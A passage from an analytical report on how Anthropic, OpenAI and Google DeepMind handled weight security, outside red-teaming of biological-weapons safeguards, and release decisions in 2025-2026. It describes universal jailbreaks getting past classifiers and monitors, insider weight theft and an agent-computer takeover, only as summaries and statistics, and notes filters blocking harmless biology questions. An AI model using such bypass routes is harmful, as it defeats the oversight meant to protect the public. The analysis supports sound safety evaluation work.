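The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading, because the footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" and the standard covers partners under a separate criterion. Karnofsky's reading is normal among security professionals, but a reader of the policy could not have known that Anthropic intended it.

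The two then narrowed their disagreement. Karnofsky said "sophisticated insiders" was meant to refer to people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and was not sure why the policy referred instead to systems that process them. On that reading, partner employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were in scope after all. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but Karnofsky had not followed every detail of how the company vetted its partners.

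The remaining technical question was whether someone with physical access to a server can extract the weights. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can access a customer's data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in it. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the further measures data centres would need.

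Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. More importantly, the dispute showed that the standard was unclear. Six months after the release, two people at Anthropic were relying on the May amendment to answer a criticism about cloud providers, although the changelog had justified the amendment only in terms of employees. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer text. In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the exclusion in its Risk Report without specifying whether partners' staff were insiders.

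### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

The Risk Report describes ten security controls. The first is a set of limits on outbound data, which Anthropic no longer called preliminary. It said they made a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which is still more modest than its goal of making undetected theft nearly impossible. Several of the other controls make stolen credentials less useful. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even if the password is correct.

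In the same month, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the fixed lists of requirements for each safety level, but it promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the new version, concludes that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible". For weight security, that is true of the standard as amended in May 2025, but there is no comparable evidence for the earlier version.

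Version 3.0 includes a plan for "moonshot" research into protecting Anthropic from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that the company had started two moonshot projects by April.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, changed the appendix on weight security again. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is, attributes the changes throughout the document mainly to AI models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. Better attack tools matter because ASL-3 separates attackers by skill. If a model can find new flaws and link them into an attack, an ordinary criminal group could do what only about ten non-state groups could when Anthropic wrote the standard.

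### Google DeepMind and RAND's security levels

Google DeepMind expressed its security claim using a scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | RAND's rough measure of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
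| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state programmes in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not match any single level. Like level 3, it covers organised cybercrime, but the amendment removed the insiders best placed to steal the weights from its scope. Protection against insiders is a key goal of level 3, so the amendment moved the standard further from that level.

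Google DeepMind said that its security for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think already matched level 2, which its framework recommends for the CBRN critical capability level. Level 2 is meant to stop a lone professional but not a criminal syndicate. On paper, it is close to Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard, which calls for a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic applied that standard to models it considered safely below its threshold.

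Google's actual security may be much better than that. Anthropic offers models that require ASL-3 protection through Google's cloud and says that its protections apply there too, so Google's data centres can evidently support more than level 2. But security also depends on which Google employees can copy Gemini's weights and who has to approve it, and Google DeepMind gave little detail about such controls.

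Level 2 may also be enough for this threat. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic recommended that developers whose models could help novices build known chemical or biological weapons take "precautions against opportunistic theft". It recommended security roughly equal to level 4 only for more dangerous models, such as those that could help expert teams develop new weapons, and said it could not commit to that level unilaterally. If Anthropic is right about the novice threat, Google DeepMind's level was adequate and ASL-3 required more than was necessary. This conclusion depends on the same assumption as the May amendment, that people seeking weapons are unlikely to benefit from a theft by someone more capable.

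### OpenAI's paragraph on security

OpenAI's security requirements were the second most specific of the three developers', after Anthropic's, but OpenAI published the least evidence of meeting them. The ChatGPT agent system card covers security in one general paragraph. It mentions protections such as access control and monitoring, but does not go through the practices that OpenAI's framework requires for High models or state that OpenAI met its High security standard.

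The omission does not show that OpenAI's security was poor. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to protect its weights, and it may have assessed its compliance in the full Safeguards Report, which it kept private. But it could have stated that the required practices were in place, or given the date of its latest outside audit, without helping anyone steal the model. Anthropic's May report had gaps, but it included enough detail for critics to find and debate the weak points.

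## Outside testing before release and the repair of what it found

OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders attack their safeguards before release, and some attackers got through at each company. The testers included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI also brought in FAR.AI and, for GPT-5, Gray Swan, a security firm with an online platform for attacking AI models, while Anthropic ran a bug bounty.

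| Model | Testers | What they attacked | Time or effort | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Bounty participants | New classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 to 18 May | With other testing, a few potentially effective jailbreaks |
| Claude Opus 4 | UK AISI, CAISI | Several versions of the classifiers | Not published | A range of weaknesses, some found only after release |
| ChatGPT agent | 16 biosafety PhDs | Pre-release agent with early filters | Not published | 16 of 179 submissions over OpenAI's limits |
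| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial weaknesses |
| ChatGPT agent | UK AISI | o3 with older filters, then prototypes | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours | Several partial weaknesses, one possible full bypass with poor answers |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan participants | gpt-5-thinking | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports |
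| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Prototypes of the safeguards | From May | One jailbreak through every layer |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Unnamed outside groups | The model's abilities | Not published | Nothing on the safeguards |

### Attacks on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, all of whom had taken part in its earlier biosafety tests. Each picked a scoring sheet based on OpenAI's threat model and tried to get the highest-scoring answers they could. They made 110 submissions they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look.

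OpenAI reported that 16 of the 179 submissions scored above its internal risk limits. At least 94 of the 110 submissions that the experts called unsafe therefore fell below those limits. The experts may have been too cautious or the limits too generous, and outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI did not publish the limits. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many it fixed. If it fixed most of them, the early filters had failed about once per tester.

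FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three weaknesses, each of which defeated some but not all of the layers, and concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But a team could easily miss a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, since the four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge in February had needed an average of 50 hours each.

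Over four rounds of attack and repair, UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system with the institute for further testing, but that testing had not yet happened when OpenAI released the agent on 17 July.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published on 12 September, reports that UK AISI began testing in May and met OpenAI's staff about once a week through both summer launches. Unlike a criminal, the testers had a version of the model with some guardrails removed, could read the reasoning of the monitor designed to detect their attacks, and were exempt from account bans.

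The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the classifiers, which OpenAI retrained. Others concerned how OpenAI had assembled the product, which in certain configurations let harmful content enter or leave without any filter checking it. The filters' recall figures would not reveal such a fault, because recall is measured only on the content a filter receives. OpenAI fixed these faults but did not say whether it found them before or after it released ChatGPT agent.

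### Anthropic's five-day bounty

Anthropic opened its pre-launch bounty on 14 May 2025, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic and HackerOne Launch Bug Bounty Program to Stress-Test Upgraded Anti-Jailbreaking System* (2025), and set it to close on Sunday 18 May. Invited researchers could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the new classifiers.

Five days was probably too short for the bounty. In the February challenge, which lasted a week, all four people who answered all eight questions finished in the last two days. If Anthropic had stopped that challenge after five days, it would have concluded that nobody could do it. But the bounty attracted experienced people and offered more money, which may have partly made up for the shorter time.

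The schedule also left little time for repairs. The bounty closed four days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic estimated that a quick repair would take one to ten days.

The bounty and Anthropic's other testing revealed several ways to get forbidden information. Anthropic wrote that the information was badly degraded in most cases, "but this has varied". It also wrote that it had "identified effective remediations", which could mean either that it had installed the remedies in the version it launched or that it only knew what they would be.

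Four months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) disclosed that both government bodies had attacked several versions of the classifiers before deployment, on models such as Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave them internal documents, unprotected versions of the models and live access to the classifiers' scores. The testers found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic decided that a patch was not enough for one of these and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

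Anthropic wrote that some of these discoveries came before deployment and some after, but did not date any of them, so outsiders cannot tell which weaknesses were unfixed on 22 May. If the weakness that forced the restructuring was one of them, the launch version had a design flaw, which is more serious than a gap in its training data.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and bars them from revealing jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without Anthropic's consent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI hoped that such bounties would encourage a culture of responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. In ordinary software security, that usually means publishing a flaw once the maker has fixed it. There is a good case for keeping the text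 of a jailbreak for weapons questions secret, but publishing how many people found one, and after how many hours, would not help attackers.

### What novices gained from a working jailbreak

Anthropic also tested how useful one of the jailbreaks was. It recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

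The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the group with the jailbreak and the group with only the internet. It concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less useful, but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would too.

The difference between the unguarded model and the jailbroken one is the stronger result, because it was large enough to detect in such small groups. The trial did not detect a difference between the jailbroken model and the internet, but this is much weaker evidence. With eight people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. The jailbroken model could therefore have helped considerably without the trial showing it.

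The jailbreak group also had trouble getting the model and the tool to work, so Anthropic gave it three days instead of the two the other groups had. Anthropic checked that the tool produced relevant answers, but the early difficulties may still have lowered the group's scores. Novices who press a button to apply someone else's jailbreak will get less out of it than an attacker who can adjust it when an answer looks wrong.

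### What the testers of GPT-5 found

OpenAI had more outside testing done on GPT-5, or at least published more of it. FAR.AI spent 80 hours in one week attacking the model through the API. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring, though the answers it got that way were much worse. OpenAI said that it was working on some of these weaknesses and would strengthen the system after release.

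Participants on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98 per cent. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and examined ten from each. It found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It also found that the other two contained nothing dangerous and that the automatic grader had misjudged them.

That is a good result for the monitor, with two reservations. Even with no misses in a check of 58 real cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5 per cent, or roughly 14 of the 277 reports. And if OpenAI ran the monitor only afterwards, as "would have blocked" suggests, the participants had no chance to adapt to it.

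UK AISI again got further than the other testers. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse, although the monitor flagged the output. One jailbreak got through every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it released GPT-5 and published the system card on 7 August. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

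In September, OpenAI cited more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards, but probably far fewer were spent on biology. The GPT-5 system card gives the same figure for all the outside red-teaming of that model, by more than 400 people, on subjects that included planning violent attacks and hijacking the model through web pages. The biology campaign with published hours, by 19 people using the API, took about 380 hours.

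### Deep Think's unnamed testers

Google DeepMind also used outside groups, but to examine what Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could do. The groups chose their own methods, and Google DeepMind published only their interim findings on the model's abilities. It did not name the groups or say whether the red teams that attacked the model's safeguards included anyone from outside the company.

UK AISI may have tested Google's safeguards without either side announcing it. Xander Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that their team had worked with most of the leading developers over two years, and gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. But there is no published result from an outside attack on Deep Think's safeguards.

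### How rapid response works

Developers expect some jailbreaks to remain after testing, so they also need a way to repair the filters quickly. Anthropic relies on rapid response, in which engineers retrain a filter on machine-written imitations of a reported jailbreak and then redeploy it.

Most of the benefit comes from the imitations. In *Rapid Response*, researchers gave a filter one example of each of six known types of jailbreak. Retraining on the examples alone left an average attack success rate of 12 per cent, which dropped to about 1.3 per cent with 1,000 imitations of each type.

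Anthropic repeated the exercise on about 16,000 prompts from the people who had attacked its first prototype. It split the prompts by date, trained a filter on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. Attack success fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. If the halves were equal in size, about 40 prompts succeeded instead of about 880.

This is a fair test of whether a filter can learn from one month's attacks to stop the next month's. But the same pool of people wrote both months' attacks against the same system, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. An outsider with a new method would be harder to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that some attacks would bypass this kind of repair entirely and require different defences.

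The repair also made the filter more likely to block harmless questions. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought it could reverse most of this increase by training on more harmless biology. If it could not, and each repair added the same amount, five repairs, including this one, would raise the rate to about 36 per cent.

The method's main advantage is speed. Anthropic could make a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. Anthropic expected fixes for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months. The restructuring that followed the government testers' discovery seems to have been one of these slower fixes.

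OpenAI described a similar process without giving times. A dedicated team collects reports from its own bounty program, social media and ordinary traffic, then patches the filters or retrains the model. After the launch of ChatGPT agent, CAISI found a way to take over the computer the agent was using, which succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This shows that OpenAI's engineers could move quickly, but the attack exploited security flaws rather than jailbreaking the model to answer weapons questions, and a filter might be harder to repair. Google DeepMind said that it could update its measures "rapidly" but gave no example.

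According to *Rapid Response*, the approach is suitable only if the developer learns of a jailbreak before malicious users have done much with it, and if a single answer is not enough to cause great harm. The first condition depends on who finds the jailbreak and whether they tell anyone. The second is the same assumption about long weapons projects that all three developers rely on.

### One day in five to ten

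Anthropic cited the speed of its repairs to support its forecast that a strong, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days.

The share of days depends on how many such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts:

$$\text{share of days} = \frac{N \times (D + R)}{365}$$

Here *N* is the number of jailbreaks in a year, and *D* and *R* are the number of days Anthropic takes to notice and to repair each one. The formula assumes that no two jailbreaks overlap. The forecast allows three to seven jailbreaks a year if noticing and repairing each one takes ten days in total, and 18 to 36 if it takes two. But a single jailbreak that needs a 60-day redesign would make the stricter version of the forecast wrong and use up most of the days the looser version allows.

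Anthropic had evidence for *R*, at least for the easier repairs, but little for *N*. It argued that strong jailbreaks were hard to find, that few people would bother to look because the filters blocked so little, and that the bounty would bring most discoveries to its attention. These are sensible reasons to expect a low *N*, but they are not enough to estimate it. No classifier of this kind had yet protected a widely used model for long, so Anthropic had no track record to extrapolate from.

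The forecast also leaves out jailbreaks that an attacker finds and keeps private, however long they work. Anthropic considered these unlikely to matter, because the attacker would have to find one well before the many people looking for bounties or publicity did. That seems right for a novice working alone, but it is less convincing when a skilled person finds a jailbreak and sells it, although Anthropic paid companies to watch for such sales.

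Results from the February challenge make the exposed days less alarming than they sound. Even people with a jailbreak that worked on seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of grader feedback. A novice who found a jailbreak online and had no grader would struggle to get reliable answers for a whole project in a day or two.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. If strong jailbreaks cost that much, few will end up on public forums. But both models came out more than a year after Claude Opus 4 and had newer defences.

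Anthropic's expectation about outages was less accurate. In a footnote to the forecast, Anthropic wrote that it expected periods when its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions to be rare, and that it would treat any such period as worse than a public jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The main forecast could still be right, because outside vendors had vetted these people and the gap was not open to the public.

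### Did the testing work, or was the system unfinished?

UK AISI was finding ways through OpenAI's safeguards until shortly before the launches, and one of them was still open when OpenAI released GPT-5. This could mean that the testing worked, since OpenAI could fix each weakness the institute found before criminals used it, or that OpenAI released an unfinished system.

The first reading has real support. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger over the summer. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it triggered many moderation flags in the process. The government bodies published little themselves. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies with giving the institute the deep access it needed, and NIST (2025), the US standards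 agency, mentions "concrete security improvements". Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The two bodies would hardly have done so if they thought the posts were misleading, but the companies still chose which findings to describe.

The flags are limited evidence that OpenAI would have stopped a real attacker. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers, so nobody observed whether the flags would have led to a ban before the attack was ready. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts.

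The argument for the second reading is that the discoveries had not stopped. A developer whose testers find a universal jailbreak in the last round has reason to expect another, whereas a last round that finds nothing gives it some reason to think that little is left. OpenAI published the total of seven but not the number found in each round, so readers can't tell whether the count fell, as in four, two, one and none, or persisted, as in one, two, two and two. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, Anthropic's defences first held out against universal jailbreaks in testing in January 2026, eight months after Claude Opus 4.

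The testing was clearly worth doing, and it made the products safer. But whether the safeguards were ready depends on which problems remained after the repairs, and the available evidence suggests the safeguards were unfinished.

### What a retest would have added

A patch may stop a reported attack but miss a close variant. It may also interfere with another part of the product. OpenAI knew that it had patched seven attacks on ChatGPT agent, but it had no independent evidence that the patches would withstand attempts to get around them until UK AISI attacked the patched version.

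A second team could also have helped to estimate how many weaknesses were left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works roughly for flaws:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of flaws that two teams find independently, and *m* is the number that both find. If one team finds seven flaws, another finds five, and four are the same, the estimated total is about nine, so the teams have found nearly all of them. If only one is the same, the estimate is 35. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so in practice its estimate is too low. OpenAI had several teams attack ChatGPT agent but did not publish how much their findings overlapped.

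The best clue to what a retest would have found comes from GPT-5, which used the same filter models as ChatGPT agent. Within three weeks of the agent's release, UK AISI had a jailbreak that got past them. The jailbreak also had to defeat GPT-5's own training, so it might not have worked unchanged on the agent. But the filters probably already had the weakness on 17 July, and one more round of testing would have had a good chance of finding it.

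Anthropic also left the equivalent test until after release, opening its bounty on Claude Opus 4 itself on launch day. Testers can still find problems then, but customers already have the product. In September 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* made the same objection, that the institute would miss the period when a developer can still change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic could withhold the model because its arrangement with the institute was voluntary.

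UK AISI ran four rounds of testing in the seven to eleven weeks between its start in May and the release of ChatGPT agent, about two to three weeks per round. At that pace, OpenAI could probably have had the patched agent retested by the time it released GPT-5.

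## How the release decisions were made and how far deadlines shaped them

No outsider had to approve any of the three releases. Each company judged its own safeguards, using documents written by its own staff.

| Developer | Who judged the safeguards | Main document | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards report | The report, without the detailed threat models |
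| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group advised, and the chief executive or a delegate decided | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | A summary in the system card |
| Google DeepMind | The Responsibility and Safety Council | Safety case | A short description in the model card |

### How each company signed off

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helped to organise the work as well as judge it. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised the officer, wrote in a personal essay in February 2026 that the officer met regularly with people from many departments. According to the essay, staff also brought the officer into decisions that could affect how well the filters resisted jailbreaks. This close involvement helps an officer understand the system, but it also means they are partly judging their own work.

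The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent and which is meant to hold the company accountable. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the trust seemed to be behind schedule. It was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

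Anthropic wrote its safeguards report for both its board and the public. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that gathering the information in one place made the biggest weaknesses much easier to see. The report also mildly discouraged later changes. When someone proposed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update.

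OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can accept whatever risk remains. The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations.

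OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a release, but it may summarise or redact the information. The published information on ChatGPT agent does not explain how the group dealt with chemical threats, which the published filter design did not cover. The group may have seen evidence about these threats in the full Safeguards Report, or it may have accepted the gap.

Google DeepMind published neither its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think nor the council's reasons for accepting it. Outsiders know that the council reviewed the safety case, but not what it asked or whether it demanded changes.

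### What a plan and a scramble would each predict

Companies that planned ahead would have had safeguards running before they needed them, settled their rules early, and moved a release date when a test went badly. Companies rushing to meet a fixed date would probably have changed their rules late, built safeguards that covered less than the threshold did, and finished tests after launch. A project can show both patterns, because work that starts a year ahead can still end in a rush.

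The precautionary designations are evidence of planning. The capability tests were ambiguous enough that a company without safeguards could have argued that its model was below the threshold, but OpenAI chose not to. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations. OpenAI had also tried out its filters on o3 three months earlier, when its own rules did not require them.

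But a company may find it easier to be cautious when its safeguards are nearly ready. Karnofsky described a case at Anthropic where they were not. The company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next set of thresholds within two years, and staff understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the protections were on track.

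Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But the account suggests that a developer is more willing to make a precautionary designation partly when it can handle the consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI could do so in 2025 because they had already done much of the work.

### Rules rewritten before release

OpenAI replaced its framework 93 days before it released ChatGPT agent, and some of the changes made its safeguard requirements easier to meet. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the categories that trigger mandatory safeguards, arguing that building them requires classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get. It also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

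Other changes made the new framework more demanding. It introduced the Safeguards Report and required a separate assessment of each safeguard. OpenAI had previously rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now called "flawed". A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, but that score is a poor measure of what an attacker with a jailbreak could get from it.

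OpenAI said it had until then considered its models safe because of their limitations. It expected to need reliable safeguards and "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". This looks more like preparation than last-minute evasion, but it is less reassuring because OpenAI narrowed the list of weapons at the same time.

Anthropic changed its insider rule eight days before release, which is harder to explain as planning. Karnofsky recalled that people disagreed about what the ASL-3 Security Standard was for. Some believed it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, while others believed the company was not aiming to stop such employees. Karnofsky thought the first goal was unrealistic given how little time Anthropic turned out to have. The amendment adopted the second view.

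Karnofsky supported Anthropic's approach, and his remark is the best first-hand evidence that time limited what the company could achieve. He did not say that lack of time caused the amendment.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. Defining the next level early lets a developer know what the next danger looks like before it trains a model that might pose it. Lovely reported that Anthropic had broken this promise. It was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4, yet it said it had ruled out the model's need for the ASL-4 Standard.

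A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that in October 2024 Anthropic had redefined the levels as sets of protections and dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. After Lovely's article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model nearing a threshold, and that the current policy did not set these out in detail.

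Anthropic's May 2025 policy set a higher CBRN threshold, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against it before release. But the policy did not specify the protections that a model above that threshold would need, and Anthropic promised more information in a future update. Anthropic could therefore judge whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it had not publicly set out what it would do if a later model did.

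The dispute over Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 is weak evidence that the release was rushed. Anthropic had dropped the promise about seven months earlier, and defining ASL-4 would not have strengthened the ASL-3 filters. The dispute better supports Lovely's broader complaint that Anthropic could withdraw a commitment without much public scrutiny. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but its main version history did not explicitly mention it.

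### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework covers the possibility that a rival releases a model with High capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". In that case, OpenAI's own safeguards would do less good, because an attacker could use the rival's model. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its requirements under these conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
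- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can check it. The comparison with the rival may offer little protection, because even a weak filter is more protective than a rival's lack of safeguards. OpenAI itself assesses the remaining condition, which concerns overall risk.

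Rivals can also affect an ordinary release decision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. The framework does not require a special announcement when these factors affect the group's judgment. A rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's existing ones look more acceptable without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

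Anthropic's policy had a similar escape clause. According to Karnofsky, the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Karnofsky saw the appendix mainly as a statement of intentions and expected it to do little good or harm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had relaxed its safeguards because of a rival.

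### Would more time have settled the capability question?

None of the three developers knew at launch whether its model had crossed the threshold, and Google DeepMind had only interim results from its outside testers. A few more weeks of testing would probably not have given a clear answer, so the launches were not necessarily rushed.

When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it explained why the risk was hard to assess. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that the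 company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A developer that waited to be certain whether a model was over the capability threshold might wait through several generations of models. Releasing a model without that certainty is reasonable, provided its safeguards are good enough for a model over the threshold.

OpenAI also appeared to be testing faster. Lovely cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. In its framework that month, OpenAI wrote that it could deploy better models "more often than ever" and needed tests that could keep up. It planned to use automated tests for every covered release and slower expert studies when it needed more evidence.

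Shortening capability tests does less harm when a company already assumes that its model has dangerous capabilities. Shorter safeguard tests are more worrying, because a missed weakness stays in the product. OpenAI's framework says that its Safety Advisory Group can ask for further safeguard tests before recommending release. For ChatGPT agent, an obvious further test was a new round of attacks by UK AISI after the seven repairs, but OpenAI released the agent before that happened.

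### What ASL-3 cost Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Karnofsky's account was more detailed and less favorable.

By that account, researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have become as good at resisting them without something very much like the policy. The policy acted as a deadline well before Claude Opus 4 had a release date, because the company knew it would eventually need strong filters to launch a sufficiently capable model.

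Besides the research, engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update the products whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and worked with the partners that run Claude on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky credited the policy with getting them to cooperate, since everyone knew the leadership had publicly committed to the goal.

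Karnofsky was "pretty uncertain" whether the effort was worthwhile. He thought the researchers might have done something more useful with their time, and that moderate protection on many subjects might be better than strong protection on a few.

Karnofsky had more doubts about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build up its security capacity, which Karnofsky thought was good. But the company concentrated on a few measures to protect the weights, above all the limits on outbound data. Karnofsky worried that it had therefore neglected the "unsexy" work of making many small improvements that help against a wide range of attacks. Karnofsky also thought Anthropic would probably meet the less demanding reading of the standard even without the limits on outbound data.

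If that is right, Anthropic spent much of its effort on a control it did not strictly need for compliance and gave less attention to ordinary weaknesses. That is more consistent with Anthropic taking the threat of theft seriously but having to choose a few large projects than with it only trying to pass its own test with as little effort as possible.

The release dates probably had more effect on the work the companies left unfinished, such as Anthropic's filters for non-biological weapons and the retest of OpenAI's repairs. Neither company reported delaying Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent to finish this work. They may have delayed privately, but only Google DeepMind publicly held back its model, and it gave testing as the reason.

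### Why Anthropic gave up binding commitments

Anthropic changed how it sets deadlines because of its experience with ASL-3. The first version of its policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, still began with a commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

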